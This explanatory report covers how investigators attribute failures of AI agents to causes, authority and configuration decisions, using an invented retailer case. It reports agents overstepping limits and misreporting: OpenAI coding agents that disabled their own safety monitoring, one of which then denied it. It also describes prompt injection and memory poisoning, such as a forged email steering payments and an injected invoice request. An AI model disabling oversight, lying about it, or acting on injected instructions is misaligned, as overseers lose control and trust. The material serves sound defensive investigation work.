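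*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures with full traces and environments that can be run again. With the full trace, an attribution agent found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, it found the step in 17%, which is good evidence against keeping only outputs. Letting the attribution agent rerun parts of the system raised its score only to 33.3%, or about seven more failures. Replay evidently helps less when the investigator can't tell which steps are worth testing.

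Some of the low scores may result from asking for a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* finds that failures often have several plausible attributions, and traces much of the pessimism about language models to benchmarks that accept only one. For example, two causes may each have been sufficient to produce the failure. Experts also disagree. On TraceElephant, their first-round agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

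Definitions of where a failure occurred also differ. If an agent makes a mistake and a later agent whose job is to catch it misses it, Chen and colleagues place the failure at the missed check, while the earliest-correction rule places it at the original mistake. A replay can show that correcting either step would have made the task succeed, but it can't determine whose job the check was, which is a separate question of responsibility.

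In all these benchmarks, the answer must be a step in the trace. This limitation matters more to the retailer than any score. A credential without a daily limit is not a step, so even a perfect method could not identify it.

### Attribution inside the prompt

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which earlier text made the model choose an action, whether or not the task failed. In one example, a customer only wants news of a delayed parcel, but the customer service agent issues a refund, influenced by a memory that refunds had earned high scores.

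Their method has two stages. It reveals the history to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a step of reasoning. At each stage it calculates the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. A component's score is the gain in log-probability when it appears:

gᵢ = log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

If the saved note raised the probability of the payment request from 0.02 to 0.60, its gain would be the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.02, or about 3.4. An irrelevant message would have a gain near zero.

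The second stage scores each sentence within the most influential components by adding two measures, "drop" and "hold". Drop is how much the action's log-probability falls when the method deletes the sentence, which indicates whether the sentence was necessary. Hold compares the action's log-probability given only that sentence with its log-probability given the full context, which indicates whether the sentence was sufficient.

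Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs that they designed, using the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both the agent and the model under analysis. In one run, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an assistant leaked private data after reading an email, and the method singled out the injected instruction. Five people marked the sentences they thought had driven each action, and only sentences that all five chose counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for deletion alone.

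Eight hand-made runs are a small test, and agreement with human readers shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is true. The scores also depend on order, so if the note and the forged letter contain the same account number, nearly all the gain is assigned to whichever comes first. Hold would identify the later one as sufficient, but only if the first stage had already selected its component. The method also requires the model's probabilities for an exact piece of text, so a company that receives only finished answers from its provider can't use it on that model.

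### Memory as a delayed cause

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, summarises the problem with an agent's stored information as "past events become future causes". It distinguishes permission to store an item from activation authority, its term for the item's right to influence a later decision. A system can keep a document without treating its contents as an instruction. Harmless information can also become dangerous when an agent reuses it with more authority or in a wider context than it had originally.

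The account number in the retailer's note came from an email, where it was a claim by an unknown sender. If the agent saved it to memory as "customer's account number", the note recorded that claim as a fact. An investigator can test the effect of this change separately by keeping the note, adding its true source, and counting the wrong payments again.

A stored item may exist in several places. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared disk images of a computer before and after actions by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The agent keeps important facts in plain text files that it loads as context, and it can write daily memory logs. A database holds pieces of text with embeddings, numerical representations that let the agent search by meaning. Full session transcripts are in separate files. If an investigator deletes the retailer's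 note from one place and the agent finds a copy in another, the replay will wrongly suggest that the note made no difference, because either copy is sufficient to cause the action.

A note stored in an agent's memory has no influence until it reaches the prompt. If the agent has to search its memory, the wording of a request may determine whether the note appears. Finding the note on disk therefore proves only that it was available, and the investigator needs a trace of what the agent read.

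Because the cause spans two runs, the investigator may have to replay both. The rate of 60 wrong payments in 100 applies when the note is already in memory. Suppose that in replays of the earlier run, the agent saves the forged number 40 times in 100. With a 2% chance of a wrong payment when the note is absent, the chance that such an email leads to a wrong payment is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.252, or about 25%. Filtering what the agent may save would change only the 40% rate at which it saves the forged number.

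### Mistaking memory for the model

A company that overlooks memory is likely to blame the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied this error in a system of three agents that wrote reports from a shared document store. They placed false policy documents in the store, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in their reports that real policy prohibited. The system's safety score fell to 19% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after 20.

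They then applied the three log-reading methods from Who&When to 64 cases of confirmed harm, all caused by the false documents. One method identified the model as the cause in all 64, another identified memory in 32 and the model in 32, and the third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. The paper's abstract states that the attribution system identified the model in all 64 failures, but only one of the three methods did so. The methods were designed to find the agent and step responsible for a failure, not to choose between memory and the model.

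Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that a misaligned model with clean memory could produce exactly the same session logs as a sound model with a poisoned memory. If the proof holds, nobody can tell the two apart from those logs alone. Their results seem more encouraging in practice. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent's reasoning cited the false document as its authority, so an investigator who read that reasoning would know which document to check, though not that it was false.

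Changing an agent's memory and rerunning the system identifies the cause of an action much better than reading the log. Ahad and colleagues deleted stored entries one at a time, beginning with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the system after each deletion. They treated the first entry whose deletion stopped the harm as the cause. This method found the right entry in 21 of 24 attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. These samples are small, and zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. A further attack scenario was uninformative because the harm did not recur when they reran the system.

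In the three missed scenarios, one model kept including patient identifiers after the false document had been removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the system's stored outputs. Deleting an original entry may therefore leave its effects in later ones, and the survey of self-evolving agents notes that few studies test for this. Deleting entries one at a time would also miss two false entries that were each sufficient to cause the action, as the but-for test does, because the remaining entry would still cause it.

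Another experiment shows how much it matters when a system loses the record of where an item came from. An existing defence that labels untrusted documents lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues stored the label permanently with the document and removed certain instructions from labelled documents on retrieval, which blocked 107 of 110 attacks. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

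Blaming the model leads to the wrong repair. In the refund case, switching to another model would cut the wrong payments from 60 in 100 to 35, but the stranger's account number would still be in memory. After a few correct refunds, the retailer might well conclude that it had solved the problem.

### What limits a replay

To replay an action, the investigator must rebuild the system that acted, and the model is often the hardest part. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or withdraw the version that was in use. If the retailer's unchanged replays then produced 20 wrong payments instead of 60, the retailer could not tell how much of the difference came from the update. Running the changed and unchanged conditions on the same day keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the current model. A fixed version number helps only if the provider keeps that version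 available.

Even with the right version, some randomness remains. Gruber and Hilgert warn that "identical inputs need not yield identical traces", because the model, its environment and the changing context together determine which tools the agent uses. Investigators can deal with this by repeating the run when the action is fairly common. But if the agent pays a wrong account once in 1,000 runs, 100 unchanged replays have a 90% chance of containing no wrong payment, which would leave the investigator with nothing to compare.

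External services also change. By the time of the investigation, the bank may have closed the stranger's account, and the payment provider may have added a check on account names. The investigator can keep these changes from affecting the replay by feeding the agent the replies in the original trace, if nobody has deleted or altered them. But this works only while the replay follows the original path. Without the note, the agent might query the payment provider for the account the customer used last. It made no such query in the original run, so the investigator has to invent a reply or get one from the live service. The count of 2 wrong payments in 100 would then depend partly on that reply, so the retailer should record which replies were real.

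## Under whose authority the agent acted

Replays can show the retailer that a saved note led its agent to pay a stranger. They can't show whether anyone had authorised such a payment. To answer that, the retailer has to find out what people had delegated to the agent, and it has to keep four facts apart:

- Identity is which account acted.
- Permission is what that account was technically able to do.
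- Authority is what a person entitled to decide had delegated.
- Cause is whatever made a difference to the action.

Security engineers use authentication to check identity and authorisation to decide whether to allow a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that people often conflate the two. Confirming that a request came from a particular agent doesn't establish that the agent may take that action for that person. The word "authorisation" is also confusing, because a system "authorises" any request that matches a stored permission, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

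Each of the four can be present without the other three. In the table, the action is a payment from the retailer's account.

| | Identity | Permission | Authority | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting program whose login can only read balances | Yes | No | No | No |
| A forgotten test key that can make payments but names nobody | No | Yes | No | No |
| A new clerk whom the head of support has asked to pay refunds, but who has no login yet | No | No | Yes | No |
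| The forger who sent the email | No | No | No | Yes |
| The refund agent, paying the stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The payment provider's log records only identity and permission. A valid credential and an accepted request therefore don't prove that the retailer authorised the payment, because a system can permit an action that nobody authorised. The "broader permissions than expected" that Amazon reported in the Kiro case were also a mismatch between permission and authority.

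### From the head of support to the payment provider

An authority chain is the sequence of delegations from a person to the account that carried out the action. The retailer has only one agent, so its chain is short. To see what can go wrong at each hop, suppose it had split the work between a planning agent and a payments sub-agent:

1. The head of support asks the planning agent to refund €4,800 to the customer's own account.
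2. The planning agent finds the stranger's account number in memory. It tells the sub-agent to pay that account in ten parts of €480, and leaves out the customer's name.
3. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number.
4. The tool adds the retailer's credential and sends the request to the payment provider.
5. The provider checks the credential and pays.

From step 3 onwards, nothing in the request connects it to the customer. Surapani and colleagues describe how this happens in chains of agents, where each hop may compress, change or lose the context until the credential on the final call identifies the software that made the call but not the person it was for.

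The chain of authority starts with the head of support, even though the customer wanted the money. A customer has no power over the retailer's account and so cannot delegate any. The customer's request is a reason to pay, but it does not authorize the payment.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for governing agents while they run, gives a rule for how much authority remains at the end of a chain. It is the intersection of the authorities along the way, or whatever every link allows:

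authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person who starts the chain, and p₁ to pₖ are the agents that follow. Adding a link can narrow the authority or leave it unchanged, but can't widen it. The next table applies the rule to invented scopes for the refund. It includes the tool and the credential because their permissions also limit what can happen.

| Link | Who may receive money | How much |
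|---|---|---|
| Head of support's request | This customer, at their own account | €4,800 in total |
| Planning agent | Any customer with a refund due | The amount owed |
| Payments sub-agent | Any customer | €500 per payment without approval |
| Payment tool | Any account | No limit |
| Credential | Any account | No limit |
| **Intersection** | This customer, at their own account | €4,800 in total, and €500 per payment without approval |

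The ten payments of €480 would have been within the intersection if they had gone to the customer. They went to the stranger instead, so all ten were outside it and nobody had authorised any of the €4,800, although the credential allowed every payment.

A limit on the total is harder to enforce than a limit on the payee. If the software tests each payment separately, as the retailer's approval rule did, an eleventh payment of €480 to the customer would pass every test and bring the total to €5,280. The scopes therefore have to depend on what the agent has already paid. Surapani and colleagues found a similar weakness in limits on information. None of the ten families of mechanisms they compared enforces a cumulative-use limit derived from the task.

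In practice, authority can appear to grow along the chain. A tool often checks only the credential of the agent that calls it, so a sub-agent with a narrow task can use all of the tool's functions. Besanson proposes that tools run under the intersected authority passed down the chain. An outside payment provider can't be expected to do this, because it receives no information about the chain. Besanson therefore places each check at the deepest layer that has the information to perform it. In the two-agent version, the deepest layer that has the customer's identity is the planning agent's. If the retailer passed a customer number to the payment tool and let the tool look up the account on file, the check could happen just before the money leaves. The check would have to use the customer record, because the wrong number came from the agent's memory.

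Some actions need authority from more than one person. Besanson distinguishes "all-of" authority, where everyone concerned must agree, from "any-of" authority, where one qualified person is enough. A refund above €500 is all-of if it needs both the head of support's request and an approver's consent. The approval itself is any-of if any one of three managers can give it. All-of is the default in SARC, and if the authorities along a chain have nothing in common, the workflow stops.

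The rule works only if someone has expressed each scope in a form that software can compare, but people usually delegate in ordinary sentences. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets", which states a goal but sets no limit on operations, recipients or time. In the refund case, the answer depends entirely on the first row of the table, which is the row least likely to exist in writing.

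### Tokens that name the person and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the owner's password. The software receives a token and presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a service can trade one token for another that suits the next service in a chain. The new token can work in two ways.

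With impersonation, the agent receives a person's rights within some context, and the service can't distinguish the agent from the person. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The token's "sub" (subject) field names the person, and its "act" (actor) field names the agent acting for them. In the two-agent refund, the subject would be the head of support and the actor would be the payments sub-agent. A second "act" field nested inside the first would name the planning agent. Another field, "may_act", can specify in advance who is allowed to act for the subject.

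The nested fields record earlier actors but do not enforce the intersection rule. A service that receives the token must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". The server that issues the token therefore has to narrow the token's scope at each exchange, because nothing else does. The exchange also does not tightly link the new token to the old one. If the head of support withdraws the first token, the second may still work, which leaves the agent with permission but no authority.

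Even a token that names both parties may not identify the refund. Ordinary OAuth scopes are broad, and Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add transaction details, such as the payee and the amount.

Many organisations record less than this. If the retailer's agent used the head of support's login, the payment provider's log would show the head of support making ten payments. The agent could also do anything that login allows, and the retailer couldn't lock out the agent without locking out the person. An impersonation token can at least have a narrow scope and expire quickly, but it still identifies only one party.

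If the refund agent and an agent that pays suppliers shared a key, the provider's log couldn't show which of them had paid the stranger, so the retailer would depend entirely on its own traces. The key would also need every permission that either agent needs, so each agent would hold the union of the two scopes, although the rule requires an intersection.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices, calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are difficult to replace. Anyone who holds such a key can use it. The draft also requires that the language model never have access to credentials, so that an injected instruction can't make it reveal them. That requirement would not have protected the retailer, because the refund agent's model never needed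 access to the key. The payment tool used it on the agent's behalf.

### Calls that nobody can tie to a task

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that pass authentication but that nobody can tie to a task a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. (*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses "agent attribution gap" for a different problem, in which the evidence about an agent's actions is split between the affected service and the model vendor.)

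*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an external API through a third party's software and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. The paper proposes measuring such gaps by the share of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. In the two-agent refund, a log of tool calls alone would score zero out of ten, even though it would correctly identify the sub-agent every time.

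It is unclear how common the gap is. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. The survey can't support that figure, because an organisation that could trace agent actions in nine of its ten environments would still be counted in the other 72%.

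*AI Identity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, when agents delegate to further agents, the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". This is hard to establish, because nobody can survey every production system, but it is at least consistent with the review by Surapani and colleagues. In that review, the methods for signing each step of an agent's delegation had reached the prototype stage at most, and only within single organisations.

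Closing the gap would not settle the retailer's question, because the ten payments belong to an authorised task, the refund of €4,800, but went to the wrong account. Signatures would not settle it either. Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated a task, but not that the person intended a specific later action, because that action also depends on the model's choices.

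Besanson's solution is to attach six fields to every entry in the trace, called an attribution tuple:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

For the first payment in the two-agent version, the fields would contain:

- **P**, the chain of people and agents behind the call: the head of support, the planning agent and the payments sub-agent.
- **planner**, the agent that selected the action: the planning agent.
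- **executor**, the agent that issued the tool call: the payments sub-agent.
- **tool**, the tool that it called: the payment tool.
- **auth**, the intersected authority when the call ran: up to €4,800 to this customer's own account, with approval for any payment above €500.
- **C_eval**, the constraints that the system evaluated, with the results: the approval rule, passed.

An investigator who compared "auth" with the account number in the tool call would see that the payment was unauthorised. The last field contains no check on the payee or the day's total, so the investigator would also know that neither check ran. But no field in the tuple records the text that influenced the planner, so the forged note would not appear, and the investigator would have to search the rest of the trace for the cause of the payment.

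SARC also requires the trace to be a tree that keeps every sub-agent's tuple. Besanson warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" loses the difference between a delegated decision and an autonomous one. The evidence for SARC so far comes from a simulated procurement task with 50 random seeds. SARC allowed no violations of its hard constraints as long as the checks were exact. The simulation tested enforcement, so it doesn't show whether the tuple would help investigators reach correct findings about a real incident.

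### Which identity standards exist

A chain that crosses company boundaries works only if everyone's software uses the same formats. Token exchange is the most settled part. After public review and formal approval, it became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet protocols.

The guidance specific to AI agents is still in draft. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which means it agreed to work on the text but did not approve it as a standard. The group has since replaced it with its own version. The original draft mostly explains how to apply existing protocols and defines no new ones. Under its approach, a token identifies the agent and the user in separate fields. An audit record must include both, along with the resource, the action requested, the decision and the time. The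 record is not required to include the task or intermediate agents, though the draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain.

The draft also states that turning an agent's "mission" into specific permissions is outside its scope. This limit is reasonable for a document about protocols, but it leaves out the step that turns an instruction like "refund this customer" into a specific payee and amount.

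*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, addresses the narrower problem that existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. That version of the proposal was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), published on 5 February, is a draft concept paper made up largely of questions, such as which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate the technology was still being planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk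 scheduled for 10 November. The retailer could adopt token exchange today, but it has no finished standard for agents to follow.

### Valid credentials without authority

Norm Hardy described the best-known case of this kind in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable software, had permission to write to files in its own directory so it could keep statistics on the language features people used. That directory also held the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, gave its name as the destination, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it holds authority from more than one source and has no way to determine which to use.

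The intersection rule would have correctly blocked the debugging output, because the user had no authority over the billing file. But applied to the whole run, it would also have stopped the compiler from updating its statistics, a legitimate write to another file in the same directory. The compiler was working for both the user and the operator of the computer, so the rule gives the right result only if the system can identify which of them each write is for.

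Capability-based systems solve this by having the user pass the compiler a file reference that carries the user's permission to write to that file. The compiler uses that reference for debugging output and its own reference for the statistics. Surapani and colleagues consider this a structural fix, but they found no agent framework that applies it end to end.

An agent that obeys an injected instruction is a confused deputy too. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the payment goes through with a valid credential. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that the credential doesn't reveal the problem because it records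 a permission at the time of issue, and an injection can change the agent's behaviour after the check has succeeded.

Emails often contain legitimate requests, and an assistant whose task is to handle whatever suppliers ask for may well have authority to act on them. In the invoice case, the user did tell the agent to work through the inbox, but the limit on its authority is clear only because "summarise" implies just reading. When the task is vaguer, the investigator has to establish what the person meant to delegate, and can't determine that from the token or the model's reasoning.

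Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent which has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it writes anything in the same session. This would work for the invoices, but the refund agent read the forged email in a different run, three weeks before it paid. The rule would have helped there only if the saved note had kept a label marking its source as untrusted.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases that involved no outside attacker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that both agents were doing internal coding jobs. One of them had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off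 security alerts.

The agents evidently had the permissions they needed, since the changes took effect, but that doesn't show they had the authority. An instruction to keep quiet in a chat app doesn't delegate the power to turn off alerts, even if turning them off is one way to comply. An earlier link in the chain also matters, because if the person who gave the instruction wasn't entitled to disable the monitoring, the intersection excludes the action however the agents interpreted their instructions.

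OpenAI hasn't yet determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The answer matters a great deal for finding the cause and fixing it, but much less for authority, because nobody had delegated that authority to the agents in either case. The agent's denial is weak evidence about both cause and authority, and an investigator would learn more by comparing the configuration before and after the run.

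*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests handling such doubts before the agent acts. At set points in a long chain, an agent would either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human for an updated transfer of authority. The first option is difficult to apply to software, which can't pay damages, so some company would have to accept the liability for it. Surapani and colleagues point out a problem with the second option, that people who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically. Kasselman and colleagues add that a click on "approve" in the agent's own interface is not enough. The approval has to lead to a grant from the authorisation server, which an investigator can later find.

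## Who decided the operating conditions

The retailer's delegations show that nobody had authorised the ten payments to the stranger, but not who had set up an agent that could make them. To find that out, the retailer has to look at its authorising decisions. An authorising decision is a human decision, or a failure to decide, that fixed one of the operating conditions.

An authorising decision lasts longer and covers more than permission for a single task. A manager's approval of a €600 refund covers one payment, but the risk reviewer's decision to set the approval threshold at €500 affects every refund until somebody changes it. People can also make an authorising decision without noticing. A user who gives CodeBuddy permanent approval, for example, may be thinking only of the current task.

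Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found that terms of service treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, and so treat "delegation" as "use". Treude would separate responsibility for initiating an action, approving a plan, executing a change and deploying it. Configuring the agent belongs on that list too, because someone who asks an agent for a refund has usually chosen none of the conditions below.

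| Operating condition | What someone decides | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Which version runs, with which filters | Always the newest version |
| Instructions and goals | What the agent should do and avoid | Pay refunds, with no ban on instalments |
| Tools | Which functions the agent can call | Email, memory and payments in one agent |
| Permission scope | What each credential allows | Any account, no daily limit |
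| Memory retention | What the agent may save, and for how long | Facts from any email, for 90 days |
| Approval thresholds | Which actions wait for a person | Payments above €500, each checked separately |
| Monitoring | What sets off an alert, and who receives it | Alerts go to the duty supervisor |
| Outside services | Which providers, on what terms | A payment provider that doesn't check account names |

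### From the payment to the decision

Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, argues that an organisation has to establish how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. For an agent, four links can connect an action to the decisions behind it:

1. The action carries a run identifier. The orchestration layer attaches the run's number to each €480 payment.
2. The run identifier points to a snapshot, a fixed copy of the configuration in force during that run.
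3. Each setting in the snapshot points to a change record, the entry someone made when the setting last changed.
4. The change record gives the people who proposed and approved the change, their reason, the risks they knew of and an expiry date.

Without the snapshot, an investigator may read today's approval rule and assume it applied on the day of the loss. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a trace can record tool calls without recording the version of the policy that allowed them.

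Software engineers have long kept such snapshots as part of configuration management, which *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts to agents. Each edit to a prompt, tool, model or policy creates a new revision and leaves the old one intact. A "release baseline" lists the exact revisions of everything in a complete system, and each run links back to the revisions it used. The retailer could then rebuild the agent as it stood on the day of the payments. Quessadda-Vial tried the method on configurations from three agent frameworks and not on real incidents, so the results show that such records are feasible but not that they help investigators. Such records are also uncommon. Quessadda-Vial compared five platforms for monitoring and managing AI applications and found that all five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to fix a baseline of the whole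 configuration.

A snapshot can mislead if it identifies its contents only by label, because a label such as "refund rules, version 7" can stay the same while the rules change. A digest, a short string computed from the content, changes with any edit. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running models and agents. None described a default record with a digest covering the model version, instructions, tools and runtime settings together. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 keep numbered versions by default, but what runs can sometimes change without a new version. A revision in Google's Vertex AI stores the addresses of files and not their contents, and a routing rule on Vercel can change which model answers without a new deployment. The survey used language models to grade what vendors document,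 so actual practice may be better or worse than it reports.

The investigator needs two snapshots in the refund case, because the platform engineer may have changed the memory settings between the run that saved the note and the run that paid the refund. The earlier snapshot contains the setting that let the forged note into memory. The note is run data, which Quessadda-Vial keeps separate from configuration, so the investigator has to look for it in the trace.

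Change records also have weaknesses. Azarang requires that an approval come from someone entitled to give it, cover what was deployed, and come after the evidence it relies on, but found no platform that checks this order. Only 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms record approvals by default, compared with 13 of 20 platforms for conventional software delivery. One system overwrites its "last modified by" field at every edit, so the name of someone who corrects a typo replaces the name of the person who made the decision.

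Besanson would record part of the link in the rule itself when software enforces the rule. Each constraint in SARC must specify its source, its class, its test, when the software checks it, and the response. The retailer's rule would list the refund policy as its source, test whether a payment exceeds €500, run before the payment tool, and hold any payment over that limit for a person. An auditor could compare this specification with the trace and find ten correct passes. Besanson concedes that a poorly chosen test leaves a system "auditable against the wrong specification", which is the retailer's situation.

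How much an organisation should record depends on who will read the records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its approach, called reviewability, on English administrative law, under which courts examine how a public body reached a decision. It divides automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and each stage into steps such as procurement, impact assessment and deployment. At every step, the organisation keeps records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. Recording everything would make the useful records hard to find and create privacy risks.

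Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice departs from written procedure. For the retailer, this means taking the snapshot from the running system, not the design document. Procurement files also matter, because the contract with the payment provider may show whether the provider offered daily limits. The framework covers automated decisions in general and has no steps for an agent's permissions or memory, so the retailer would have to add those.

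### The retailer's four settings

Suppose the links lead to the following records, which are invented like the rest of the case.

| Setting | Proposed by | Approved by | Reason | Risk known at the time | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: save facts from any email | Platform engineer | Head of support | Customers had to repeat their details | Notes may contain personal data | None |
| Approval rule: stop adding up payments to the same account | Head of support | Risk reviewer | Held refunds piled up during a sale | A refund could be split | After two weeks, four months before the loss |
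| Credential: no daily limit | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |
| Model: always the newest version | Platform engineer | Nobody | Improvements arrive automatically | None listed | None |

The approval rule used to add up the day's payments to each account, and would have held the second €480 payment because it brought the total to €960. The head of support and the risk reviewer suspended this daily check for a two-week sale, and nobody restored it. The current setting therefore reflects two authorising decisions, the suspension and the failure to end it, and the second is much harder to defend.

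The memory record shows that two people thought about privacy, but no sign that they thought about forgery. The entry for the model can be traced to the engineer's choice of "newest", but only the snapshot could show which version ran.

### Where the links break

**Inherited defaults.** The credential has no change record because nobody changed anything. The payment provider issued it without a limit, and the finance systems owner left it that way. A snapshot therefore has to include the value in effect for every setting, including those nobody changed. Defaults can be hard to determine. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) studied the documentation of four coding agents and the platform controls around them, and found fifteen mechanisms that force a check before work proceeds. Vendors stated the default setting for six, and Farrag and Saber had to infer it for the other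 nine.

A provider can change a model, its filters or its system prompt without telling customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. Only two published a central list matching general model names to the dated versions behind them. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation. A customer who relies on a model's name can miss even a documented change. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, kept its name through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

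The retailer can trace the model setting to the platform engineer, but people at the provider decided on the update. Choosing a dated version would help, although the filters around the model might still change. Replicate, a hosting company, offers stronger identification by giving each deployment a digest, which lets a customer check later that the model is the same.

An expiry date in the change record for an emergency exception has no effect unless a person or system acts on it. If the software had restored the full approval rule after two weeks, a named person would have had to make a new decision to keep it suspended. A company can also search for expired exceptions that are still active before a loss occurs.

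**Settings changed by an agent.** An agent can change settings itself, as OpenAI's coding agents did when they weakened the company's safety monitoring. The investigator then has to find whoever gave the agent access to the settings. Software can also approve changes. Farrag and Saber describe a Cursor product that evaluates code changes and records its own approval when the risk falls below a threshold a human configured once. The human decision behind each approval is the choice of that threshold, but Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions.

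A saved note can have much the same effect as a changed setting. The stranger's account number determined where the refund went, but it never passed through a change process.

Neither the platform engineer nor the risk reviewer decided that an unknown sender could choose who got paid, but their two decisions together allowed it. The engineer set up the agent's memory without considering payments, and the reviewer didn't know what the agent could remember when considering payments. Quessadda-Vial's model includes dependencies between configuration items, so a change to one can prompt a review of the others. This would have caught the problem only if someone had already recorded that the payment tool depended on memory.

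### Recording a decision by omission

After the loss, the retailer may be tempted to fill in the missing change record for the credential. That would create the impression that somebody had considered a limit. A separate entry, dated to the investigation, is more honest. It should contain:

- the value in effect and its origin (unlimited, the payment provider's default)
- the person whose role covered the setting, and the document that assigned the role
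- the occasions for considering it, such as the day the retailer obtained the credential
- the information available on those occasions
- the places where the investigator looked for a record.

The last item follows Azarang's practice of listing the pages checked for every "absent" grade, so that anyone can refute the grade by producing a page that was missed. This precaution is sensible because when Farrag and Saber had other readers retest eight of their claims that something was absent from the documentation, the readers refuted five.

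The entry should also record whether the finance systems owner considered a limit and rejected it or never thought of one. Records of rejected options, which Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping for data collection, would help show which happened. If no role covered the limit, the omission belongs to whoever divided up the roles. The retailer can prevent much of this uncertainty by issuing credentials only through a form that requires either a limit or a reason for having none.

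### What accident investigators add

An investigator who follows only the four links may list individual decisions but miss the arrangements behind them. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues drew on, covers those arrangements in its levels for supervision and organisational influences.

In the refund case, the agent's payments take the place of the unsafe act, and the forged note and unlimited credential are preconditions. Running the agent for four months on an expired exception falls under supervision. At the organisational level, the retailer let staff obtain credentials without considering a limit, and had no joint review of memory and payments. The classification helps an investigator search for factors, but the investigator still needs replays to find out whether a factor made a difference.

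Nancy Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator maps who controls what and what feedback each person receives, then asks why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The finance systems owner controlled the credential but saw no daily totals. The risk reviewer controlled the approval rule but received no reminder when the exception expired. An investigator looking for a careless employee could easily miss two simple fixes, a daily report for the owner and a reminder for the reviewer.

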